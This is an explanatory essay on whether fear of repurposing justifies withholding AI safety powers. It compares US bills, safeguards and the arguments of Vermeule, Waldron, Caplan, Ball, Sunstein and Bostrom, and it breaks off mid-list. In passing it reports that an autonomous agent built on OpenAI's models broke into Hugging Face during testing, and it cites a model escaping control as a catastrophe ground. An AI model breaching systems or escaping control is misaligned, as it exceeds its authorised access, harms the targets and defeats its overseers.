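# What evidence should decide whether fear of repurposing justifies withholding an AI safety power

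## What is being decided, and in what terms

An AI safety power is a legal authority that a legislature gives to a public body so that it can prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped to design, or an attack on a power grid by a system that its developer no longer controls. These powers range from requiring a company to tell officials what it is building to letting officials stop it. Critics of such powers mostly accept that these catastrophes would be worth preventing, but they worry about what else the holder might do with the power. The holder is the body that exercises the power, together with whoever can direct that body. The critics fear repurposing, which is the use of a power for an end, a target or a user other than those for which the legislature granted it. For example, an agency that can hold back a company's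 main product has leverage over that company, and that leverage works just as well for silencing a critic as for stopping a disaster. The question is what evidence should decide whether the fear of repurposing justifies withholding the power.

### The powers on offer

Reporting duties are the type of AI safety power that American legislatures have enacted. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). Congress is considering similar duties. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). According to *Congress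 moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, every developer above that threshold would have to meet transparency requirements and report incidents. Larger developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register.

Inspection goes further, because officials look for themselves. In the simplest version, they would visit the data centres that host training runs, the long computations that produce models, and check what the chips are doing. The closest proposal in the leading bills is in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI firms to test models before the firms used them internally or released them. The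 draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

Federal testing of AI models before release is currently voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but it authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government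 missed its deadline.

Licensing reverses that last rule, so nothing can be released without approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require licences for advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, not yet a bill, which would require a company worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress, with conditions that include union bargaining and board seats.

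Several proposals also include orders to halt. The order in the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers even models a company uses only in-house, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The SAFE AI sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even a developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a version and shared it privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The proposals differ a good deal in who may act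 and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | House bill; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A covered incident that has already happened | In a House committee |
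| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control | Private draft |

Congress has not yet enacted any of these stronger powers. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the president opposes binding AI rules, and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours them, points out that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

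### What repurposing would look like

To make the terms concrete, suppose a legislature creates an agency that may inspect any training run above a computing threshold. If the agency finds that the resulting model poses a catastrophic risk, it may delay the model's release for up to 90 days. Call this the inspect-and-delay power. It is well within the range of real proposals. The longest review under the American AI Security Act is 60 days, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The example leaves open who appoints the agency's head, whether a judge must confirm the finding and whether the statute ever expires, because people on different sides of the argument would settle those details differently.

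Repurposing of the inspect-and-delay power could take four forms:

- **New purpose.** The agency dislikes the political slant of a model's answers and delays it, with "catastrophic risk" written on the order.
- **New target.** Inspectors whose mandate was the largest training runs begin to turn up at university laboratories, or keep returning to the one company whose founder has criticised the government.
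- **New user.** The agency's staff stay the same, but an intelligence service or the president's office acquires the right to tell them whom to inspect.
- **New data.** Inspections produce records of customers, training material and security weaknesses, and the police ask for copies.

The forms combine easily. A request for customer records, for instance, usually brings a new user and a new purpose along with it.

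Repurposing can happen gradually. The literature on surveillance and databases has long called such gradual expansion function creep. Koops (2021) presents *The concept of function creep* as the first proper analysis of the term, and defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. According to the longer abstract reproduced by The Living Library, this qualitative change distinguishes function creep from innovation. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same, and it is therefore contestable because people have had a change in kind without the debate it calls for. On Koops's account, the pejorative term serves to expose the change and demand the missing debate, but it doesn't settle how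 that debate should come out.

The legislature could, for example, lower the computing threshold for the inspect-and-delay power tenfold, then tenfold again. Each amendment would be a technical adjustment, but together they would extend a regime for a handful of giant companies to most of the industry. The same could happen without any amendment, because a fixed threshold covers more developers every year as computing gets cheaper.

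Koops wrote about data-processing systems, so his definition fits the records that inspectors collect but applies only by analogy to an agency's authority to delay a product. The AI Now Institute has published a different objection, that function creep should not be treated as an exception because the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and people should expect repurposing as part of their normal operation. That seems persuasive for a database, which anyone with access can query for a new reason. It seems less persuasive for a power to delay, which somebody has to invoke by name, within 90 days, against a company with lawyers.

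Critics and defenders tend to blur the distinction between repurposing that is covert or unlawful and repurposing that a legislature approves in public by majority vote. An official who delays a model over its politics has broken the statute, and a court or auditor who sees the file could say so. Legislative extensions are harder to guard against. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) opens with a committee on terrorism legislation that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend surveillance on vague grounds from terrorism to serious crime in general, because that would take sweeping and dubious changes to criminal procedure. The committee treated the need for new law as the obstacle, but a legislature can make new law. Judicial review of individual orders, the usual remedy for unlawful use, offers little protection against an extension the legislature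 has approved. People disagree about whether such an extension should count as abuse, and any figure for how often governments repurpose security powers depends on the answer.

### How far "safety" stretches

A holder can also end up far from the original aim without any breach or amendment of the mandate, if its wording is loose enough. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find that the central word, "safety", has a wider meaning when people apply it to AI than it has in safety science, the engineering discipline behind industrial safety standards. In safety science, a safe system is one free of unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Applied to AI, the word has spread to new kinds of harm, among them biased hiring decisions, the erosion of democratic processes and human extinction, and to milder harm, such as anxiety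 or emotional dependence on a chatbot. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

Fearnley and Habli's evidence is a collection of statements by governments, institutes and researchers. It shows that some people use "safety" in the wider sense, but not how common this is or whether any agency has acted on it. They decline to call the widening good or bad, though they see one benefit: a broad concept forces developers to spell out which harms they claim to have dealt with. They also find that existential risk is itself one of the additions, so supporters of AI safety powers can't defend a catastrophe-only mandate simply as the original meaning of "safety".

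If the statute creating the inspect-and-delay power let the agency act against "unsafe" models, and a court read that word in its wide sense, officials could lawfully delay a model because it spread misinformation before an election. They would be ruling on political speech under a power that the legislature granted with pandemics and power grids in mind, without anyone having had to lie about its purpose.

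Definitions are the obvious remedy, and small differences in them matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws count deaths, injuries or damage as a catastrophic risk only if they arise from a single incident, whereas a federal draft of June 2026 left that condition out. On its face, the federal wording would allow many separate harms to count together as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft leaves much less room for interpretation because it specifies a number of deaths, a dollar figure and a closed list of causes.

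But a tightly worded power may not cover the incidents it was meant to address. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover the kind of incident that prompted it.

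### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature can therefore make two mistakes. It can grant the inspect-and-delay power, which the holder then uses against a rival or a critic. Or it can withhold the power, and a model that the agency would have caught is released and kills people.

Both descriptions depend on what would have happened otherwise. A catastrophe after a refusal shows that refusing was a mistake only if inspectors would have spotted the danger and 90 days would have been long enough for someone to act on it. Similarly, harassment of a critic counts against the grant only if the government could not have done it as easily with powers it already had. The two mistakes can occur together, since a government could abuse the power for years and still miss the one model that mattered. Withholding can also mean delay. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures,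 apart from emergency orders, would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider very long at the present pace of AI.

People take four positions on how to choose between these risks. Some would withhold a power until its supporters have proven that its limits hold. Others would grant it because nobody can undo the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A third group weighs both dangers without favoring either side by default, and a fourth applies the human-rights test for intrusive measures, which is whether the power is necessary and proportionate. They disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly answer: how often governments repurpose security powers, what the likely holder has already done (including its use of such powers against AI companies in 2026), whether the power works, whether a society can undo wrongly granting it or wrongly withholding it, whether safeguards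 last, and who ends up with the power if the state does not get it. Even with those facts settled, they would still need to decide how to compare the two risks without counting anything twice, which side has to prove its case, and how strong that proof must be.

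## The case for withholding a power until its limits are proven

Critics who would withhold an AI safety power until its supporters show that its limits hold are making an old constitutional argument. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, reconstructs it as charitably as he can in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* before rejecting it. He compares it to the precautionary principle in the regulation of drugs and nuclear plants. Under the strictest form of that principle, regulators must reject a new technology until somebody has shown that it is safe. Under precautionary constitutionalism, the people who want a new government power must likewise show that officials won't abuse it, and if nobody can tell, the legislature should refuse.

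### Safeguards before powers

The purest version of this case comes from the Antifederalists, who opposed the American Constitution in 1787 and 1788. Chief Justice John Marshall, in his biography of George Washington, later mocked them for treating the mere possibility that a power could be abused as "a conclusive argument against its being bestowed". One of them, Robert Yates, writing as Brutus, came close to arguing this. He proposed as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure them. Taken literally, that would rule out armies and taxes, since a government can injure people with either.

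David Hume's version is easier to defend. In designing a constitution, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". As Vermeule reads him, Hume didn't think all officials were knaves, only that constitutions work better if their designers assume they are. One reason is that a bad official may do much more harm than a good one does good. Suppose a good agency head does one unit of good with the inspect-and-delay power and a bad one does 20 units of harm. The power then does more harm than good on average if more than one agency head in 21 (just under 5 per cent) is bad. Supporters of the power would dispute the ratio, because preventing one mass-casualty attack could be worth far more than one unit.

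When the designers have no defensible estimate of how many office-holders will be bad, Vermeule says they may do best to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule suited the Antifederalists, who feared despotism most and saw refusal as fairly safe. It suits decisions about an AI safety power less well, because the worst outcome of refusing one is also a catastrophe.

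The argument is strongest on timing. Courts mostly act after the fact, and by then an official may have used a power to cripple the opponents who would have corrected him. Vermeule illustrates this with a law of the Roman consul Publicola, which allowed anyone to kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could prove the crime afterwards. Plutarch explained that such a man might escape notice until he was too powerful to bring to trial. Vermeule adds that political risks may have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but likelier than under a bell curve. If so, a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the worst that a power could do.

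This argument concerns powers that could be abused at any time, even if they never expand. The Antifederalists feared a standing army because it could stage a coup in any year, whether or not it had grown. A delay order against a critic's model just before an election would be a danger of the same kind. People often confuse this argument with the fear of a slippery slope, where each step makes the next one likelier, as when a legislature lowers the computing threshold for inspections and then finds it easier to lower it again. Evidence that agencies rarely expand their remits would answer that fear but not this argument.

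The wording of a power also matters more when the feared harm is enormous. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a case about Communist advocacy, the Supreme Court asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified restricting speech. With AI, that formula could justify almost anything. If officials may cite a possible billion deaths, even a one-in-a-million chance means a thousand expected deaths. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) replaced the formula, allowing states to punish advocacy only if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of an "imminent" catastrophic risk would similarly prevent officials from relying on tiny probabilities, but it could also stop them from acting early, when a delay might do the most good.

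Most people in this tradition accepted some power. The Antifederalists would have banned peacetime armies except for small garrisons and troops to meet an imminent invasion. The Constitution permitted armies but limited military appropriations to two years. More recently, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that presidential emergency powers lapse unless Congress renews them by ever larger supermajorities. In Vermeule's reconstruction, a good system of safeguards is redundant, so that a second check catches what the first one misses, and robust, so that the officials it constrains can't easily dismantle it.

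### What the scales leave out

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, wrote "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003) when politicians were calling for a new balance between the two after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks the image of scales misleads people about what they are trading. When people give up some liberty, the state gains power, and it can harm them too. The terrorist threat doesn't reduce that danger. So when people give up liberty to be safer from terrorists, they also give up some of their safety from officials.

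Weighing liberty against security also hides whose liberty is lost. Most Americans gave up little after 2001, while a small number, many of them Muslims or foreigners, faced detention and surveillance. The majority was largely trading other people's liberty for its own security. A harsh measure may also satisfy the demand that the government do something without making an attack any less likely, yet people often take the gain in security for granted. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about mass surveillance as a defence against engineered pandemics. It argues that surveillance is worth having only if a government actually uses it to stop the pandemic and doesn't do greater harm with it afterwards, and that both are doubtful.

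Waldron also suggests that some liberties shouldn't be weighed against other considerations at all. He says the rule against imprisoning people whom the government doesn't intend to charge is like the chess rule against moving one's king into check. A player can't make that move, however useful it would be.

Most of this also applies to the inspect-and-delay power. The power lets officials do more to a company, and its supporters may be assuming that 90 days is long enough to make a difference. The point about who bears the burden applies less well, because the developers who would face most of the orders are among the richest companies in the world and can defend themselves far better than a detained immigrant can. It applies better to a small laboratory that can't survive three months without revenue.

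*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* argues that Waldron stops short of a firm conclusion, and replies with the classical theory of the social contract, in which people set up a state in order to be safe. On that theory, safety is a precondition of liberty, so the two can't be balanced. Michaelsen, in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security* (2006), also rejects the balance but disputes that safety must come first. He argues that if rights begin only once the government has created a secure environment, the government can never meet the demand for security, and rights become luxuries for quiet times. Waldron later acknowledged that his 2003 article hadn't explicitly addressed whether people need security before they can enjoy any rights, and he took up the question in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009). The omission matters a good deal here because people who die in a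 catastrophe lose all their liberties.

Giving up the metaphor of balance doesn't avoid the comparison either. Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, observes that opponents of new security measures rely on the idea of balance even as they reject it. Waldron does this in his first point, where he asks people to compare the danger from terrorists with the danger from the state.

### Cures that bring their own catastrophe

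In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability to the worst case, a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for a thousand years or more. He admits that the figure rests on guesswork, but says that stating a number at least lets other people see what would change his mind.

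Caplan starts from how such regimes ended. The Nazis fell to military defeat. The Soviet Union and Maoist China softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the most important reason for this was that party elites could see freer and richer countries nearby. A regime could shut out such comparisons by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals or neighbours to envy, so it could stagnate safely.

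The number of independent countries therefore matters most in his estimates:

| Condition | Caplan's probability of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

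Caplan worries that fear of other catastrophes could push the world towards the 25 per cent case. People would unite the world's governments against some danger, and the union could then become worse than the danger. He thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because many problems people once called intolerable turned out to be better than the cure. He also argues that totalitarian governments are bad at spotting disasters because officials fear reporting bad news. If he is right, an abused safety power could make the catastrophe it was meant to prevent more likely. For example, an engineer who has seen the agency punish critics may keep quiet about a dangerous test result.

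But his numbers give little support to withholding a national inspection power, because such a power leaves the number of countries unchanged. He even doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because it wouldn't expose the hidden sceptics within the party who eventually take over. His estimate bears much more on proposals for a world AI authority that could overrule governments. Yet he concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own warning, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

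### A regulator with a filing cabinet

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, describes how a modest AI regulator might go wrong. He discusses the Frontier Model Division, which an earlier version of California's SB 1047 would have created. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Formally, the division would have received and filed safety certifications from developers, with no authority to approve models. Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups within 10 to 20 years, and that regulators respond to political pressure.

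Suppose the expected catastrophes don't arrive, and the division's staff have little to do and a budget to defend. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI or choose cheaper private schools that use it, and public schools start to close. The teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature ask the division, as the state's experts on these models, to investigate. The division has no authority over education, but its staff can reread, less generously, the certifications in which developers gave "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They send a stern letter and then a subpoena, and perhaps a lawsuit follows. The next year, the legislature rewards them with more staff and wider authority. In the version of the bill that Ball read, the division could also change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular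 use), and so bring more of them under its control.

The story is plausible because nobody in it needs to be corrupt. The division's staff respond to ordinary incentives, and at each step they can say that they are enforcing safety law. But the story is hypothetical, because legislators removed the division from the bill before passing it, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved. The vaguer the standard in the files, the easier the story is to believe. "Reasonable assurance" leaves far more room for a second reading than a rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

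The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that the federal executive has already gone beyond what Ball feared. Earlier in the year the administration had imposed export controls on a leading AI developer with, in Cato's view, little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, then said that the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato objects that no statute written for the purpose defines when the executive may act. Officials can act without publishing criteria or reasons and without meeting any threshold of danger, and the company has nowhere to appeal. Companies may therefore sign "voluntary" agreements because they fear what would happen if they refused.

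Cato expects officials to use this freedom against speech. A president could punish a company because he considered its model "too woke" or said it spread misinformation, and call the punishment safety policy. Cato points to the Federal Trade Commission, which is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and also intends to treat some ideological bias in AI as a deceptive business practice. The same agency would then have a safety case against a company while claiming authority to police its politics.

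When the executive gives no reasons, a company can still sue on the ground that officials punished it for protected speech, so Cato probably goes too far in saying that it can't turn to the courts. But the company would have to prove the officials' motive without a written decision, and if its product is off the market, it may settle before it can do so.

### What would count as proof

None of these critics sets out a test that a power must pass, but their objections imply several. Cato's would be the easiest to satisfy, because most of what it asks for can be checked in the text of a statute: a named agency, criteria, a threshold, published reasons and a right of appeal. Testing Ball's worry requires evidence about conduct. If he is right, investigations will follow political pressure, with more of them wherever AI threatens a well-connected profession. It would count heavily against him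 if investigations followed measured hazards through several election cycles. Answering Waldron's doubts requires evidence that the measure makes people safer and an account of who bears its burdens. A power that left independent governments free to set their own policies could satisfy Caplan.

Vermeule's reconstruction sets a harder test, under which a safeguard is proven only when it withstands an attempt to get past it. The best evidence would be cases in which a president or governor pressed an agency to misuse a comparable power and the agency refused, or a judge blocked the order before it did harm. A record with no such attempts would be little evidence that the safeguard works.

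Much of the record may also stay secret. Sagar (2009) writes in *Who Holds the Balance* that people can often deal with the abuse of state secrecy only in retrospect, and that the executive's control of the secrets can prevent even that. Inspectors of AI companies would collect trade secrets and descriptions of security flaws, so officials would have good reasons to classify the findings, but doing so would also hide an abuse.

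A demand for proof in advance may therefore be impossible to meet, because nobody can show that the limits on the inspect-and-delay power hold until someone has the power. The critics can avoid this problem by accepting evidence from similar powers, or by letting a legislature grant the power in stages, starting with reports and adding inspections and then delays if the earlier limits have survived real pressure. If they accept neither, their position amounts to Brutus's axiom. However, granting the power in stages takes years, and a supporter who expects dangerous models sooner will see it as another way of refusing.

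### Whether refusal leaves the state without the power

The argument's weakest step is assuming that a government without the statute lacks the power. If Cato's own evidence is right, the executive can already keep a model off the market without having been granted an AI safety power. Refusing the inspect-and-delay power would leave that ability in place without the criteria and appeals that a statute could have attached to it. Cato also asks for the government's role and power to be defined, which is closer to asking for a careful statute than for none.

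Ball weakens the step in a different way, because he expects the FBI and other agencies to intervene if criminals begin to use AI for serious attacks, whether or not a specialised regulator exists. He uses this to argue that the regulator would be idle, but it also implies that refusing to create one would not keep the state out. One of his readers replied that a scandal would eventually force politicians to act, and that a law passed in a moral panic would be broader and worse than a minimal one passed now. Similarly, Brookings' *Rights, Liberties, and Security* argued after 2001 that preventing mass murder is the best way to avoid a "panicky stampede" into a police state, and that courts are more likely to check the executive when Congress has set limits for them to enforce.

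Critics reply that a new statute doesn't repeal old powers unless it says so. Congress could pass the inspect-and-delay power with every safeguard that Cato wants, and the president could still use export controls when the safeguards got in his way. Improvised powers are also clumsier, because an official who has to stretch a trade law to punish an AI company has no inspectors in its buildings, no file of its security weaknesses, and a greater risk of losing in court. A standing agency would make the same punishment easier to impose and defend. The panic also isn't certain to come. Months after the Hugging Face breach, Congress still hadn't enacted any of the stronger powers, although the breach killed nobody and so was only a mild test of whether legislators panic.

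Refusing a power therefore achieves much less than the argument assumes, and how much it achieves depends on the power. If a legislature refuses compulsory inspection of training runs, it may keep officials out of data centres, because an export ban doesn't give them the right to enter. But if it refuses a power to delay releases when the executive can already block them by other means, the executive can still block them, and the refusal mainly affects which law it cites. A critic who wants refusal to protect anyone in that second case would also have to persuade the legislature to narrow the executive's existing powers.

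## The case for granting the power because the catastrophe cannot be undone

Supporters of AI safety powers argue that wrongly granting a power is easier to undo than wrongly refusing one. A court can quash an abusive delay order, and a later legislature can repeal the statute behind it. But if refusing the power lets someone release an engineered virus, no later decision can bring back the people it kills. Supporters therefore think it is riskier to wait for proof that the power's limits will hold than to grant the power without that proof.

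### Paying to keep an option open

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that when an outcome may be catastrophic, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a possible catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty in the technical sense, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, so they can't calculate an expected loss.

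The point about delay seems to apply especially to AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Sunstein has a separate principle for irreversible harms. When regulators don't know how likely or how large such a harm is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) sums up this attitude as "act, then learn" rather than "wait and learn". Sunstein compares it to buying land that contains gold when mining is still too expensive. The owner may never dig, but can start if costs fall. Likewise, an inspectorate created now may never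 delay a model, but it will have trained staff and legal authority if a dangerous one appears. If the legislature waits, it will have to draft the law and hire the inspectors while the model is already in use.

The comparison with finance is limited, though, because a legislature that creates a safety power leaves the decision to use it to whoever holds the power, while an investor who buys an option makes that decision herself. The public's loss also has no cap, whereas the investor can lose no more than the option's price.

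Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warns against eliminating the worst case when doing so would impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Repurposing is one such risk. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, if the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting is imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

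### Gardiner's conditions

One way to apply this caution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it is hard to defend as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

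The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one choice brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, taking the $50 looks sensible. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, thinks maximin is plausible when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
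2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks nobody has a basis for answering. But he thinks total ignorance is rare, because regulators can often give a range, such as between 1 and 5 per cent. Published estimates for AI catastrophe differ so much that any honest range would be very wide.

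Whether people would have to give up only a little depends on the power. A ban on advanced AI fails this condition, since Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money and health. A 90-day delay sacrifices much less, but if the model would have helped doctors treat a disease, some patients will die while they wait.

Mass death is an unacceptable outcome of refusing the power. But according to the encyclopedia, the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. In Gardiner's insurance example, a cautious buyer loses at most the premium. Granting the inspect-and-delay power guarantees no such acceptable minimum, because inspectors may miss the dangerous model and officials may use the power against their opponents.

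### When both options can end in catastrophe

Suppose the worst result of refusing the power is an AI catastrophe and the worst result of granting it is a lasting tyranny. If the two are equally bad, or nobody can say which is worse, maximin gives no answer. If the power might fail to prevent the catastrophe, maximin counts against granting it, because the worst result of granting it is then both disasters together.

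The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case with the same structure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary or may do no good. The chemical harms animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns −5 to that harm and −12 to the death of the lake. The table keeps his numbers but replaces the dead lake with an AI catastrophe and the poisoned water with abuse of the power. It uses the critics' assumption that granting the power always leads to abuse and refusing it never does. Regret is the difference between a result and the best possible result in the same circumstances.

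| | The power prevents a catastrophe | No catastrophe was coming | The catastrophe happens anyway | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the power | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Refuse it | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the power should be refused, because the worst outcome of refusing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of granting (−17). Under minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, it should be granted. On these assumptions, minimax regret favours granting whenever the abuse is less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Some decision theorists prefer it as a precautionary rule because it counts forgone benefits and can favour a precaution that may not work. Hansson, however, prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case.

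The result also depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means that everyone dies, the agency would have no one left to persecute, so the worst result is the same whether the power is granted or refused, and maximin again gives no reason to prefer either choice. If the government could commit the same abuse under existing law, the −5 belongs in both rows, and granting the power is never worse than refusing it. An appeal to caution therefore can't settle the matter for either side until someone estimates how bad the abuse would be and how much of it the new power would add.

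### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for prevention much further. He imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Punishing bombers afterwards would not have saved such a world. If one person in a million wanted to use the bomb, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people.

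According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity to prevent crime, the world has limited capacity to govern itself, and people's motives are so diverse that almost any action will appeal to somebody. Bostrom thinks that general protection requires both preventive policing to stop individuals and small groups, and global governance to stop states from defecting when their vital interests give them a reason to.

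Bostrom calls his reflections a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He accepts that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down unpopular beliefs. He also accepts that a world government might fall to a pernicious ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative, which is close to what Bryan Caplan fears. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true (The Next Web, 2019). The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

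The inspect-and-delay power is far milder than anything Bostrom discusses, since it covers a few companies with enormous training runs and doesn't extend to private homes. But if computing becomes cheap enough for small groups to train dangerous models, his reasoning would also support inspecting everyone who owns enough chips. Critics would call that function creep, while a supporter who accepts Bostrom's argument would say the power was keeping up with the danger. The supporter would be right about the power's purpose, even though inspectors would be reaching people the original legislature had never considered.

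### Deference in an emergency

Supporters who want officials to act fast can draw on *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (Vermeule later reconstructed the critics' constitutional argument). They write about courts, arguing that during an emergency judges should uphold what the government does if it has any rational basis, "which in effect means that the judges should almost always defer".

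Gary Lawson, in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, sets out how they get there. Security and liberty sometimes conflict, so somebody has to choose. Posner and Vermeule think executive officials are usually best placed to do it in an emergency, for three reasons:

- A judge's mistake costs more. In Lawson's example, wrongly insisting on a warrant before a drug raid is one thing, and wrongly insisting on one while plotters prepare to destroy buildings in New York is another.
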